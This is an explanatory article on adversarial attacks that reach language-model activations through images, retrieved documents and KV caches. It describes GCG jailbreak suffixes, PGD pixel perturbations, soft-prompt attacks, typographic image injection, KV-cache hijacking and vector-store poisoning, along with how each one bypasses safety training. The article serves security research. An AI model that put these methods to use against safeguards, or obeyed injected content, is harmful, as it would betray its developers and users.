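# Adversarial attacks on language-model activations through images and retrieved documents

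## How text, images and documents become vectors inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It first turns its input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and does all its later computation on them. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make the model produce output that its developer or user does not want. The best-known attacks consist of text, but many models now also accept images, and some retrieval systems give the model documents in a form other than text. These inputs reach the model as vectors without passing through its vocabulary, so an attacker who shapes them can cause internal states that no typed prompt produces.

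### From a prompt to vectors

A program called a tokenizer cuts a prompt, such as "The animal in this picture is a", into tokens. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in that list. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 entries for that family of open-weight models. If each word of the example is one token, the prompt becomes a row of seven numbers. With that vocabulary, the number of possible prompts of this length is finite, about 10³⁸, and there are no intermediate tokens between vocabulary entries.

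The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. The table in the largest Gemma 4 model contains 1.41 billion numbers, or roughly 5,400 per token. A token's embedding doesn't depend on context, so "picture" has the same embedding in a question about herons as in one about tax law. (Information about word order enters separately.) Typed text can therefore start the computation only from the table's 262,000 vectors, although the space they lie in has roughly 5,400 dimensions.

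### What the layers do with the vectors

A transformer processes the embeddings. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it the standard architecture for large language models.

A transformer is a stack of layers. At each position of the input the model keeps a running vector, which begins as the embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026) writes the attention part of this update as

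$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h))$$

where $h$ is the running vector and Norm rescales it to a steady size. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Its value at one position and one layer is an activation. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, whatever enters at the bottom remains a term in the sum all the way up.

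Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward network transforms every position on its own, so it cannot carry anything from one word to another. Self-attention does the carrying. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The query from one position, multiplied with the key from another, gives a score for how well the two match, and the scores decide how much of each value flows to the position that issued the query. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write:

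$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one.

Suppose the model compares the query at the last position of the example, "a", with only three keys, those of "animal", "picture" and "a" itself, and the dot products are 4, 2 and 0. If $d_k = 4$, dividing by its square root gives 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer mixes the three value vectors in these proportions, so about two-thirds of the mixture is the value vector of "animal". It then multiplies the mixture by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "a". Real models run many such comparisons in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own matrices. The 2017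 model had eight heads per layer.

A mask keeps each text position from using anything to its right, so "animal" never receives information from the later word "picture". In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. In cross-attention, text positions receive information from a separate sequence, such as image vectors. Both variants accept any vectors of the right length, and the formula contains no term for where a vector came from. Both attackers and developers who add pictures to a language model rely on this.

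### Predicting a token and storing the work

After the last layer, a final matrix and another softmax convert the vector at the last position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. For "The animal in this picture is a", with no picture attached, the model can only go by how such sentences usually continue, and common animals such as "dog" will score well. The system picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps, as Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, sets out. For a text of only three tokens, $u$, $v$ and $w$, that means:

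$$P(u, v, w) = P(u) \times P(v \mid u) \times P(w \mid u, v)$$

An attacker who wants the model to write a particular sentence can use the same product to compute how probable that sentence is after a given input, then change the input to make it more probable.

Because the mask shuts out later positions, the keys and values of "The animal in this picture is a" stay the same however long the answer grows. Serving software stores them in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. As *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model computes one query, one key and one value for each new token, appends the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with every key in the cache. For the largest Gemma 4 model, the cache for a text of 32,000 tokens takes about 1.1 gigabytes of memory.

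Beyond the first layer, the cached key and value for "picture" depend on the words before it as well as the word itself, because attention in earlier layers has already mixed in information from those words. Some services reuse cached entries between users, which gives attackers another route.

### How a picture enters

Suppose the user attaches a photograph of a heron to the prompt. A common way to bring it in has two stages. An image encoder, usually a transformer trained on pictures, cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, which is a much smaller network, then converts those vectors to the length and scale that the language model expects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used the simplest possible projector for their model LLaVA, a single learned matrix:

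$$H = W \cdot Z$$

Here $Z$ holds the encoder's output and $H$ holds vectors of the same length as word embeddings.

The system places these vectors in the sequence beside the prompt's embeddings. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the input to a LLaVA model that divides every image into 576 patches. With the seven-token example, that model would process 583 positions, only seven of which would come from the vocabulary. The model now compares the query at "a" with the 576 image keys as well as the text keys. If the keys for the patches with the bird's beak and legs match the query well, attention adds those patches' values to the last position and the probability of "heron" rises.

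Papers often call the projected vectors "visual tokens" or "soft tokens". The name can mislead, because these vectors are not chosen from a fixed vocabulary. Brightening a pixel slightly changes them slightly, and they can lie between the embeddings of real words or far from them.

Models differ in how they turn an image into vectors. *ResVision* (2026) describes Qwen3.8's encoder as working on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, after which a two-layer network merges each block of four into one vector. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes linear projectors like LLaVA's from the Q-Former, which uses cross-attention to condense an image into a fixed set of 32 vectors. In Gemma 4 models with an encoder, the maximum number of vectors per image is a setting that ranges from 70 to 1,120.

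Some newer models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 takes patches of 48 × 48 pixels and maps each into the language model's space with one large matrix multiplication. Images remain a route for attack in such models because pixels still become continuous vectors. Encoders are unlikely to disappear soon. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that most models still use a pretrained one. When they trained competing designs with the same data and total computing power, encoder-free models were worse at answering questions about images.

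Apertus 1.5, an open model, is an exception because it turns images into discrete codes. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 codes, drawn from a set added to the vocabulary after the text tokens. An attacker's image can still influence which codes appear, but the input vector at each position comes from a finite list, as it does with text.

### How a retrieved document enters

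Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model information that it did not learn in training. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds the best matches to the prompt. For the heron photograph, it might find a line from a visitor guide that lists the birds on a certain lake. Ordinarily, the software inserts that line as text. The tokenizer splits it into tokens, the system looks up their embeddings in the table, and the model processes them like the rest of the prompt.

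Many systems find documents by comparing a vector for the question with stored vectors for the documents. The language model usually receives the text of the retrieved documents, not these vectors, and anyone who inspects the finished prompt can read that text. Some less common designs give the language model vectors computed from a document.

### Two attacks made of tokens

Pasting outside text into a prompt makes prompt injection possible. For example, someone who can edit the visitor guide may add a sentence that tells the assistant to drop the user's question and do something else. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to applications that combine trusted instructions and untrusted material, such as emails or web pages, in one input. Both arrive as tokens in a single sequence, and the attention formula has no built-in rule that ranks one above the other. Training can teach a model to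 prefer the developer's instructions, but this learned preference can fail. The attacker is still limited, because the malicious text has to appear in the victim's input, where a filter has a chance to find it. The term has since widened, and *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) also applies it to instructions that an attacker encodes in images or sound.

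Prompt injection usually uses ordinary sentences that a person can write. In 2023 a different method showed that a computer could search for the tokens instead. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, called it Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It looks for a suffix, a string of tokens to append to a request that the model would normally refuse. The objective is the loss

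$$L = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

where the target is the opening of an answer that agrees to help. The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to begin that way, and Zou and colleagues relied on its tendency to carry on as it began.

An attacker can't change a token by a small amount, only swap it for another. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and a suffix of ten, more than 2.6 million single swaps are possible at every step, far too many to try. GCG estimates which swaps look promising at each position using the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the input. These estimates are rough because a swap is not a small change. The algorithm therefore draws a random sample of the promising swaps, runs the model on each, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss and repeats the process.

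### Changing pixels under a budget

Pixels are numbers, so an attacker can adjust them gradually. An adversarial example, in the original sense from image recognition, is an input that looks almost the same as a natural one but that the model gets wrong. The usual tool for making one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls the standard benchmark attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the rule for pushing a classifier away from the right answer. For an attacker who wants a particular output, the sign of the step flips:

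$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big)$$

The image at step $t$ is $x_t$, and $L$ can be the same kind of loss as in GCG, with the image in place of the suffix. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives a slope for every pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether that slope is positive or negative. Each value then moves by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that should lower the loss. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ keeps each value within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the original image.

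The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. If δ is the difference between the altered image and the original, this means ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets the attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. Jain and colleagues list other ways to measure the change, including the number of pixels that differ. A small budget matters when a person might see the image and become suspicious. An attacker who uploads an image to a chatbot in private can use any pixel values.

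### Access and success

GCG and PGD both need gradients, so the attacker must have the model's weights, which is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, and must either learn from many queries or prepare the attack on a different model and hope it works on the target. Jain and colleagues add a gray-box setting for partial knowledge, such as access to the image encoder but not to the language model behind it. This setting matters because developers often build on public encoders. Of the 65 works whose experiments the survey tabulates, 36 use black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, and 9 mix settings.

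In the white-box setting of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker has an identical copy of the model and can study it for as long as they like, but cannot read or alter the memory of the server that answers the victim.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but this rate depends heavily on how they define success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attempt as successful if the output contains none of a list of stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". That rule counts a page of gibberish as a success and a complete harmful answer containing the word "illegal" as a failure. Cao and colleagues, who try to change what a model reports about one object in a picture, count changed answers about that object and separately check that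 answers to unrelated questions stay correct. Success rates measured under these two rules cannot be compared, even if the budget and the access are the same.

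## What counts as an attack on activations

A useful definition of an attack on activations has to depend on the channel the attacker uses and the internal states that channel can produce. A model computes its activations from the prompt, so every prompt changes them, and a definition that required only such a change would include every attack on a language model.

### The reachable set

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of a reachable set to language models. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. For a given starting text, the reachable set contains every output that some added prompt would make the model produce. *When control meets large language models* (2026) uses the same definition.

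The concept carries over from outputs to activations. Let $s$ be the text that the model reads as tokens, $c$ an input that the attacker supplies, and $C$ everything that the attacker's channel accepts. If $H(s,c)$ stands for the activations that the model then computes, the attacker's reachable set is

$$R = \{H(s,c) : c \in C\}$$

In a token-level attack, $c$ consists of tokens added to the text that the model reads, whereas in an activation-level attack, $c$ arrives through another channel and moves the model into states that $s$ alone would not produce. For example, the seven tokens of "The animal in this picture is a" are the same whichever picture comes with them, but the activations at the final "a" depend on the picture. An attacker can therefore change those activations by altering the heron photograph, without changing the text.

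This definition concerns internal states, but evidence suggests that text can also be an effective way to control a model's answers. Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon and Llama models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on passages from Wikipedia. For targets among the 75 most likely next tokens, a prompt of at most ten tokens could make the target the model's top choice at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens were enough to do the same for some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary.

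### Three degrees of control

The strongest attacker makes a direct write, which means setting activation values themselves. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) did this to open-weight models in *Soft Prompt Threats*. They left the weights unchanged, appended free vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request, and adjusted those vectors with the same signed gradient steps as PGD. They omitted PGD's projection, so the vectors could grow to any size. They used a generous measure of success, counting an attack as successful if any response during the search was harmful. By this measure, attacks on single requests always succeeded on every model except Vicuna, where an attack with one free vector succeeded 99.4% of the time. This attacker needs the model on their own machine, where there is no other user to deceive and no filter to get past, and the attack bypasses the safety training only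 in that copy.

Direct writes also vary in strength. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which trains such vectors for useful tasks, ranks free vectors at the input above real words, because a free vector can match any word's embedding or take other values. It ranks free vectors at every layer higher still. The model's fixed weights still limit what any vector can achieve. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a network learned to predict tosses of coins that could have any bias. No trained prefix could make it predict optimally when the coins had only two possible biases.

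An attacker who supplies an image has a more limited kind of control, because an encoder and a projector compute the vectors. At the language model's input, this attacker can produce only

$$R_{\text{image}} = \{P(E(x)) : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $E$ the encoder and $P$ the projector. If no allowed image $x$ leads to a certain set of vectors, the attacker can't have it. The distinction is older than chatbots that accept pictures. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (2020), which adds perturbations during training to improve a model, calls changes to pixels "more rigid" than changes to the embeddings themselves.

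*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) treats image inputs as soft, or continuous, prompts. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, but the steps between them are so small that an attacker can treat the values as continuous and round them at the end.

Text gives the coarsest control, because a prompt of limited length can put the model into only finitely many states. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that, as a result, there are sets of questions for which no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers using text prompts of bounded length. Earlier work had shown that continuous prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset.

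*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) concludes that almost surely no text prompt can reproduce the state produced by activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which showed that two different prompts almost surely leave a model in different states. The squared distance between the two states is a very smooth function of the model's weights, and a function of this type is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The distance is not zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different states. Random initialisation followed by ordinary training then has probability zero of producing weights for which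 the distance is zero. Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the distance between a steered state and the state after any prompt.

They also tested this on three small models, using an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying vocabulary tokens at each position until one matches. The algorithm recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time when given steered activations.

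The theorem covers only exact matches, so a prompt might still come close enough to a steered state to have the same effect. It also leaves out quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, although a test on a 4-bit model gave the same result. Exact matching doesn't separate images from text either, because a given format allows only a finite number of images, and a vector picked at random would almost surely match none of them. The two channels differ in spacing, since an attacker can move through image vectors in tiny steps but has to jump between words.

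Different activations can also lead to similar answers. When Mishra and colleagues put 32 or 64 examples of answered harmful requests into a prompt, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but the examples moved its activations farther from the steered ones. On a larger model, Llama-3-8B, forcing one harmless word at the start of the answer raised the attack success rate from 3.8% to 92.8%, close to the 99.0% for steering. On a version trained to withstand perturbed activations, the one-word attack never succeeded, but steering still worked 91.0% of the time. A defence that stops one text attack can therefore fail against direct writes to activations, and a successful direct write doesn't prove that a text attack exists.

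### Counting the options

The size of the reachable set, in bits, gives a first comparison of the three degrees. Suppose a model cuts a 224 × 224 colour image into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers. The image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. With ε = 8/255, each value has 17 possible levels, or fewer if it is close to black or white.

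| What the attacker chooses | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 | 20 × log₂ 128,000 | about 340 |
| Pixel changes within ε = 8/255 | 150,528 × log₂ 17 | about 615,000 |
| All 256 vectors, by direct write | 256 × 4,096 × 16 | about 16.8 million |

The image offers about 1,800 times as many bits as the text, but much of that difference comes from comparing a whole picture with a short phrase. A prompt of about 36,000 tokens, which many current models accept, would match the image. It is fairer to compare single positions. A token carries 17 bits, the pixels of one patch carry about 2,400, and a vector the attacker writes directly carries 65,536.

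The table also shows that the encoder can produce only a tiny fraction of the combinations of values the vectors could hold, even if the attacker ignores the budget. Each image produces only one set of vectors, so an attacker who stays within the budget can reach at most 2^615,000 of the 2^16,800,000 possible combinations. An attacker who uses any pixel values can reach at most about 2^1,200,000.

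### Why raw bits overstate control

A bit gives the attacker control only if changing it changes what the model does. The last binary digits of a 16-bit number often make no difference. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, counts bits in this way and adds that models very likely don't use all 16. (Fort gives the number of possible values of a 512-number vector as 2^2048. It should be 2^8192, and the formulas later in the paper use the correct 8,192 bits.)

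Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured the gap between a vector's theoretical capacity and what a model can use in practice. They placed one vector in front of a text and, keeping the model frozen, trained the vector to make the model reproduce as much of the text as possible. For Llama-3.2-1B, the vector has 2,048 16-bit numbers, or 32,768 bits, enough in theory to specify about 1,931 tokens. In practice, it reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by 2,100 to 2,300 bits, or about 7% of that capacity.

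The result was nearly the same for old books, fan fiction published after the model's release and random words, so memorisation can't explain it. But among models with about a billion parameters and the same nominal capacity, newer ones such as Llama and OLMo used more of that capacity than the older OPT and Pythia.

Even the reduced figure of 2,100 bits per vector is about 125 times what a token carries. But Kuratov and colleagues could choose any vector, and an attacker who has to go through an image encoder will probably convey less information through each position. On the other hand, reproducing a long text exactly is demanding, and an attacker who only needs the model to agree to a request may have to control just the first few words of its answer.

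### Do images and documents hand over the activations?

Fort's experiments write directly to the activations immediately after the embedding table. Controlling the vector at one position was enough to dictate up to about a hundred output tokens. Fort concedes that users of commercial models can normally send only tokens, which Schwinn and colleagues give as the reason most research on attacks has stayed with text. The practical importance of Fort's result therefore depends on whether retrieval systems and multimodal models let attackers control activations directly.

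For images, Fort cites DeepMind's Flamingo (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) and describes it as inserting image activations between those of the text tokens. LLaVA works that way, but Flamingo puts only a tag in the text sequence to mark the image's place. It converts the image into 64 vectors outside the sequence, and text positions take information from them through added cross-attention layers. The error matters little, because in both designs the image reaches the model as vectors.

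The word "directly" is a bigger problem. Flamingo's user supplies pixels, and a frozen encoder and a second network, the resampler, compute the 64 vectors from them. An attacker with access to the weights can search for pixels that push the vectors in a useful direction, but cannot set the vectors directly. Someone who posts an image therefore has the second degree of control, over an encoder's input, but Fort's argument needs the first.

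The case for documents is weaker, because Fort's description does not fit the model cited for it. Fort says that a common strategy is to encode retrieved documents and concatenate them with the prompt's activations, "skipping the token stage altogether", and cites RETRO, the retrieval model that Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021). RETRO's database stores documents as raw text tokens, along with vectors from another language model, BERT, that serve only as search keys. When the search finds a passage, an encoder reads its 128 tokens and computes vectors from them. RETRO does not join these vectors to the prompt's activations. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), which reimplements RETRO, describes how the system encodes each passage separately, joins the results to one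 another and lets the text positions draw on them through cross-attention.

An attacker who writes a document for RETRO must choose tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, which comes to about 2,170 bits per passage, and can't make the small adjustments that pixels allow. The encoder also takes in activations from the victim's prompt, so the same passage produces different vectors for different questions, and an attacker who doesn't know the question can't work out the vectors in advance. The attack still fits the definition because the passage never appears among the prompt's tokens.

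Fort assigns direct access to "whoever controls the retrieval pipeline", which is correct and more careful than the argument built on it. A person who runs the software between the encoder and the language model, or has broken into it, can replace the vectors with any others. That person could usually also rewrite the prompt or the answer, so the additional danger is smaller. The author of one web page in the index does not have this access. An earlier version, Fort (2023), *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, added that retrieval gives the attacker "an unparalleled level of control". The 2025 version drops that sentence and calls the measured laws upper bounds. That is the right reading for images, where experiments are needed to find out how close real pixels come to the bound.

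### Hard cases

Poisoned text that a retrieval system pastes into the prompt is a token-level attack, even if the system found the text by comparing vectors.

Tampering with a vector store may or may not count as an attack on activations, depending on how the vectors are used. If they are search keys, as in RETRO and ordinary retrieval systems, changing them changes which document the system picks, and the language model then processes genuine text as usual. If the language model takes in the vectors, as with precomputed document encodings, changing them is a direct write to its activations. This is the only way an outsider could get the power that Fort measured without running the pipeline, and it requires write access to the store.

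An invisible pixel change is the clearest example of an activation-level attack through an encoder. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) describes an unusual variant meant to make a model produce needlessly long answers. The attack first searches for a text prompt with that effect, then adjusts an image until most of the image's vectors lie closer to the prompt's embeddings. Random noise of the same kind had almost no effect. The attack imitates text, but it counts as activation-level because the prompt's words do not appear in the input, even as readable text in the image.

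Images of readable text are the boundary case between activation attacks and prompt injection. *SafePTR* (2025) describes FigStep, a set of 500 image–text pairs that present harmful instructions as pictures of writing. The route makes this an activation-level attack, since the instruction arrives through the image encoder and a filter that checks only the typed prompt will miss it. In most other respects it resembles prompt injection. The attacker needs no gradients and no access to the model, and software that transcribes the image recovers the instruction. A successful attack shows that the model can read text in images and that its safeguards don't cover that text, but it isn't evidence that an attacker can control activations precisely.

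In the last case, a server computes a KV cache for a document that follows hostile text, then reuses the document's part of the cache for someone else's question about it, as in the HijackKV attack by Zhang and colleagues. The attacker chose only tokens, and anyone who typed the hostile text and the document together would produce the same states. But the victim's prompt contains the document without the hostile text. Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that the cached states almost surely differ from those of a clean run, although the visible words are identical. This is therefore an activation-level attack, even though the attacker has only the control that text gives. The definition has to refer to the victim's tokens to include such cases. If the definition depended only on whether some text could produce the same states, the attack would count as token-level, and a person checking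 the victim's prompt would look for hostile words that aren't there.

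## How cross-attention mixes images and documents with text

An attacker's image or document affects an answer only if attention carries its vectors to the text positions where the model predicts the next token. Developers mainly connect outside vectors to a language model either by placing them in the prompt, where images and text share the model's self-attention, or by adding cross-attention layers that handle them separately. Models such as Chameleon, which turn an image into tokens, need neither method. The choice between the two methods determines what can dilute an attacker's vector and whether that vector displaces the user's text.

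### Image vectors in the prompt

LLaVA uses the first method, so its language model needs no new parts. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 replaces the original model's single projection matrix with a two-layer network.

Image positions pass through every layer as text positions do, and each has its own residual stream, keys and values. An image position can attend to text that comes before it, such as the developer's instructions, but the causal mask prevents it from attending to the question that follows. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* compares the projected vectors to soft prompts and notes that the vocabulary table can't be used to interpret them. Looking up the nearest word for each vector would therefore not show in words what the image contributes.

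*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) found that some attention heads, which it calls "visual heads", reliably concentrate on image positions and cluster in certain layers. The pattern appeared with language models from four families, ranging from 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. These heads probably help an attacker, because they pass on image content whether or not the attacker has altered it.

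### Gated cross-attention layers

Flamingo uses the second method. Alayrac and colleagues froze the weights of a trained language model and inserted new blocks between its layers. In each block, the text positions supply the queries and the image vectors supply the keys and values:

$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha_1) \cdot \text{CrossAttention}(h, X)$$

$$h'' = h' + \tanh(\alpha_2) \cdot \text{FeedForward}(h')$$

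Here $h$ holds the running vectors at the text positions and $X$ holds the image's 64 vectors. The gates are $\tanh(\alpha_1)$ and $\tanh(\alpha_2)$. As Vo explains, the first scales the image's contribution and the second scales the extra feed-forward step. The next frozen layer then processes $h''$ as usual.

Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Both α values start at 0, and since tanh(0) = 0, the new blocks initially add nothing and the model gives the same output as the text-only original. During training, the gates open as far as this helps the model predict text. Without the gates, the smallest Flamingo's overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.5, and training became unstable. In the version with gates, they quickly moved away from zero at every depth and tended to open wider in later layers. Alayrac and colleagues caution against strong conclusions from this trend, because the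 activations that the gates multiply may also vary in size.

A gate like this offers little protection against attacks. It is one number per layer, fixed after training, so it scales hostile and harmless images by the same factor. An attacker can also compensate for the gate with a longer value vector, provided that the encoder can produce one. If the gate is 0.46, a vector a little more than twice as long contributes as much as the original would without a gate.

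The smallest Flamingo has a new block at every layer, the 9-billion-parameter version at every fourth and the largest at every seventh. Between these blocks, self-attention can spread image information among the text positions. In a conversation with several pictures, a mask restricts each text position's cross-attention to the most recent image before it, but information from earlier images persists in the text positions that followed them. Sending a clean picture after a hostile one therefore doesn't necessarily remove the hostile picture's influence.

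Meta adopted a similar design for Llama 3.2 Vision. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which cites Flamingo, describes a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer. In the largest model, these layers add about 100 billion parameters to the language model's 405 billion. According to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), the 11-billion-parameter version divides a 560 × 560 pixel image into 1,600 patches. For each patch, it joins the outputs of six encoder layers, the earliest of which is the fourth. Altered pixels can therefore affect the language model through early stages of image processing as well as the last.

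Flamingo condenses an image into 64 vectors, while Llama 3.2 Vision uses 1,601 to 6,404, depending on resolution, according to Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*. For a 384 × 384 pixel image, they found that text positions gave most of their attention to the same small set of image vectors whatever the text was, and that this set changed little from layer to layer. When they kept about 41% of the vectors, the model's score on SEED-Bench, a test of image understanding, fell only from 72.6 to 71.4.

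These experiments used ordinary images. If the pattern holds for altered images, an attacker who influences a few well-placed patches could affect answers to many questions. Trimming the vectors would probably not help, because it keeps those that receive the most attention, and a vector that carries a successful attack is likely to be among them.

### Learned queries that summarise an image

Cross-attention can also take place before the image data reaches the language model. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Q-Former, a network of 188 million parameters that sits between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. It has 32 learned query vectors, the same for every image. These queries collect information through cross-attention from the encoder's output, which for one of the encoders consists of 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers. The Q-Former then outputs 32 vectors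 of 768 numbers, less than a tenth as many numbers in total. A linear layer converts these vectors to the length of word embeddings, and the system places them before the text. The language model's self-attention then processes them together with the prompt, as in LLaVA. Flamingo's resampler also uses learned queries, but its 64 output vectors go to the cross-attention blocks.

Li and colleagues describe the Q-Former as a bottleneck that passes on the most useful visual information and removes what is irrelevant. The network learned what is useful from ordinary pairs of images and captions, so it was not trained to reject information planted by an attacker.

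The fixed queries can even help an attacker who has the Q-Former's weights, because the attacker can tell in advance which features of an image will matter. Cao and colleagues used this to build an attack that changes pixels so that the query outputs match a target text. A more selective version also identifies the outputs that have little to do with the target and keeps them close to their values for the clean image. The attacker can then change one detail, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, with less effect on the rest of the description. The attack uses a Q-Former from the first stage of training, before its developers connect it to a language model, so the attacker doesn't need the language model.

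### Encoded documents

In RETRO, Borgeaud and colleagues apply cross-attention to documents. The system divides the running text into chunks of 64 tokens and searches for passages similar to each chunk. It can't do this search until the chunk is complete, so the chunk's last token and the first 63 tokens of the next chunk take information from the encoded passages. The first 63 tokens of the text therefore get no retrieved information.

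A poisoned passage can directly affect only 64 text positions, but self-attention can carry its influence to all later ones. The passage can also arrive partway through an answer, because the system searches again after every 64 tokens, including tokens the model has generated. The published equations contain no gate, so the cross-attention output enters the residual stream at full strength.

All the passages retrieved for one chunk share a softmax, so retrieving more clean passages could dilute a poisoned one, but only if the attacker hasn't planted several. All of this follows from RETRO's equations, not from measured attacks. It is unclear whether anyone has published an attack on a model of this type.

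*REFRAG* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) handles documents more like LLaVA handles images. It divides retrieved passages into chunks of, for example, 16 tokens. A small encoder converts each chunk into a single vector, a projection layer resizes the vector, and the language model receives it alongside the embeddings of the user's question. A passage of 2,048 tokens then takes up 128 positions. Fort's description of retrieval was wrong about RETRO but fits REFRAG, although the author of a document still chooses only its tokens.

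Unlike RETRO's encoder, REFRAG's encoder processes each chunk without the user's question, so the chunk's vector is the same for every user. An attacker who has the encoder can therefore compute the vector in advance.

REFRAG can compute the vectors once and store them. Lin and colleagues measured the time to the first token of the answer, using a context of 16,384 tokens and 16 tokens per vector. REFRAG was 16.5 times as fast as an ordinary Llama model when it used stored vectors, but only 8.6 times as fast when it had to compute them. This speedup gives operators a good reason to keep a vector store that an intruder could write to directly.

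REFRAG compresses some chunks and gives the model the others as ordinary tokens. A separate policy, which Lin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, chooses which chunks to leave uncompressed. A filter that checks the finished prompt can read only the uncompressed chunks, so it would have to check the documents before encoding. Compression is unlikely to remove a malicious instruction, because in the first stage of training the encoder and projection layer learn to produce vectors from which the frozen language model can reproduce the original tokens.

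### What a hostile vector competes with

The designs differ in which keys share the softmax's total weight of one:

| Model | What the language model receives | Keys in the same softmax |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 image vectors in the prompt | Text and image |
| BLIP-2 | 32 image vectors before the text | Text and image |
| REFRAG | One vector per document chunk, in the prompt | Text and document chunks |
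| Flamingo | 64 vectors per image, in separate layers | That image only |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1,601 to 6,404 image vectors, in separate layers | Image only |
| RETRO | 128 vectors per passage, in separate layers | Passages retrieved for that chunk |

Suppose that a hostile vector's key matches the query at some text position with a score of 6, after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and that every other key scores 0. If there are $n$ other keys, the softmax gives the hostile vector a weight of

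$$w = \frac{e^6}{e^6 + n}$$

where $e^6$ is about 403. In self-attention with 99 text keys, this comes to 403/502, or 0.80. The text is left with only 0.20 in that head. In a Flamingo block, the other keys are the remaining 63 vectors of the image, and the hostile one gets 0.86. If $\alpha_1 = 0.5$, the gate multiplies the result by tanh(0.5), which is 0.46, and the effective weight falls to 0.40.

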